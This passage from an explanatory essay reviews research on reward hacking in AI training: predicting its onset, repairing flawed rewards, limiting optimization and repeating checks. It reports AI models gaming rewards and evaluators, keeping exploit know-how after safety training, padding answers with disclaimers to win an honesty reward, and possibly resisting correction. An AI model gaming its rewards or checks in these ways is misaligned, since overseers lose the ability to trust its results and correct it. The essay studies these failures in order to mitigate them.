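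The simulator used data from 10 runs of a small model to predict the onset for a model with nearly seven times as many parameters. Across eight new training plans, its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each plan.

The initial rate of cheating did not reliably predict when the onset would come, since a model that cheated more at first could reach it later. More attempts per problem could make the onset earlier, presumably because the model had more chances to find a rare cheat. Training on easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orderings.

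Researchers can sometimes locate the turning point. Deng and colleagues did so fairly well, but they had a known loophole, a way to detect cheating and earlier runs on the same problems. Someone checking a new objective for unknown faults has none of these.

Warning signs may also appear during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment in which visible hacking appeared only once the model had a measurable understanding of how to exploit its evaluator. Safety training could partly suppress the hacking without removing this understanding, so a model that doesn't hack may still know how to exploit its evaluator.

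### When does repeated repair end?

When designers repair a fault, the optimizer may move to the nearest substitute, as Dantzig's computer moved from bran to molasses. Suppose an agent has ten cheats that all score higher than honest work. If the designer bans the best remaining cheat after each round, the agent becomes honest after ten rounds. But if the agent can find only three of the cheats, it will look honest after three rounds, and a stronger agent may later find the other seven.

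A repair can also introduce a new fault. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Rewarding such a model for citing evidence can create new shortcuts if the reward is based on keywords. A reward that checked the meaning of the evidence helped reduce hacking. Anthropic had a similar problem with a reward for honesty, which a model exploited by adding excessive disclaimers.

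It is better to remove what the cheats have in common. Luo and colleagues did this by ignoring the movement of any object that the instruction didn't mention. They also tried giving no reward if another object moved, but that failed because successful robots sometimes nudged the other drawers too.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) automates the whole sequence. The method trains an agent on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A person says which behaviour is better, and the method learns a correction that mainly lowers rewards that were too high. It then repeats the process with a new agent.

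If a repair leaves the best policy unchanged, that policy is provably at least as good as the reference, under certain assumptions. People have already compared the two policies, and if the best policy had lost, the corrected reward would have favoured something else. The proof assumes that people compare every pair of possible trajectories from the two policies without error, and that the corrected reward agrees with all their answers. It doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, and a policy that beats a poor reference may still be bad.

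The method outperformed the reference policy every time in tests on traffic, Covid and insulin tasks like Pan and colleagues', and on a small tomato-watering task. A computer made the comparisons using the true reward. When the researchers then trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer, performance held up or improved in the traffic and Covid tasks. In the insulin task it eventually got worse, so the repaired reward that had passed earlier failed under stronger optimization.

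The insulin task also shows that repairing an objective depends on which goal researchers treat as the true one. Pan and colleagues treated low cost as the patient's real goal and health risk as the flawed stand-in, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed these roles.

Anthropic's account suggests that a large company can fall behind in repairing its training environments. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. By spring, its developers were producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and cheats and configuration errors were appearing faster than it could fix them. In April, it froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before reuse, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.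 Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, so there is little sign that the repairs will end.

### Optimize less, stay close or check again?

If designers can't find every fault, they can limit how hard the system optimizes. Maier and colleagues recommend stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. They think this is justified because a very capable system might resist correction and the damage could be permanent. But designers can't know that a limit is low enough unless they can locate the turning point. A limit of 14 steps stops the delivery robot from exploiting the loop, but a designer who doesn't know about the loop has no reason to choose 14 instead of 20.

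A limit also gives up some of the benefits of training, and it may only slow a fault's growth, as with the robot that opened the wrong drawer. Limits are more useful when designers can estimate where the trouble starts. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose better orderings of the training problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average. The models also solved slightly more problems legitimately before hacking began. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon" for plans that rely on an imperfect model of the world. Within this planning length, a system can avoid a weaker form of exploitation.

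Another option is to keep the system close to behaviour that people already trust. This works well if the trusted behaviour is good. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had only a weak reference policy, staying near it did worse than repairing the reward. Closeness is also hard to measure in a way that separates harmful changes from improvements. Pan and colleagues tested several detectors that compared an agent's actions with a trusted agent's, and each did little better than guessing on at least one task.

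*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses the agent's current estimate of what makes a good result, rather than its current behaviour, to decide which experiences it learns from. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would act with and without learning from it. It learns only if, by its current estimate, doing so wouldn't lower its expected return. This reduced reward hacking in seven small simulated tasks while the agents continued to improve. But the agent needs some initial experience without hacking, and the method will preserve any mistakes in its first estimate.

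The remaining option is to repeat the check whenever the system becomes more capable. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robots, says that research on how far a robot can safely optimize a learned score is "largely undeveloped". It proposes scoring the robot at regular points in training with both the judge used for training and judges it has never trained against. If only the training judge's score rises, the robot has probably learned to exploit that judge rather than to do the task better.

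Designers can run repeated checks without knowing the turning point, but they can miss a sudden change between two checks. They can reduce this risk by testing a stronger system than the one they plan to use. For the delivery robot, they could test 20 steps of look-ahead before allowing 10. The stronger system has to run where it can't do harm, and Anthropic's incidents show that a test environment may not be as isolated as its designers believe.
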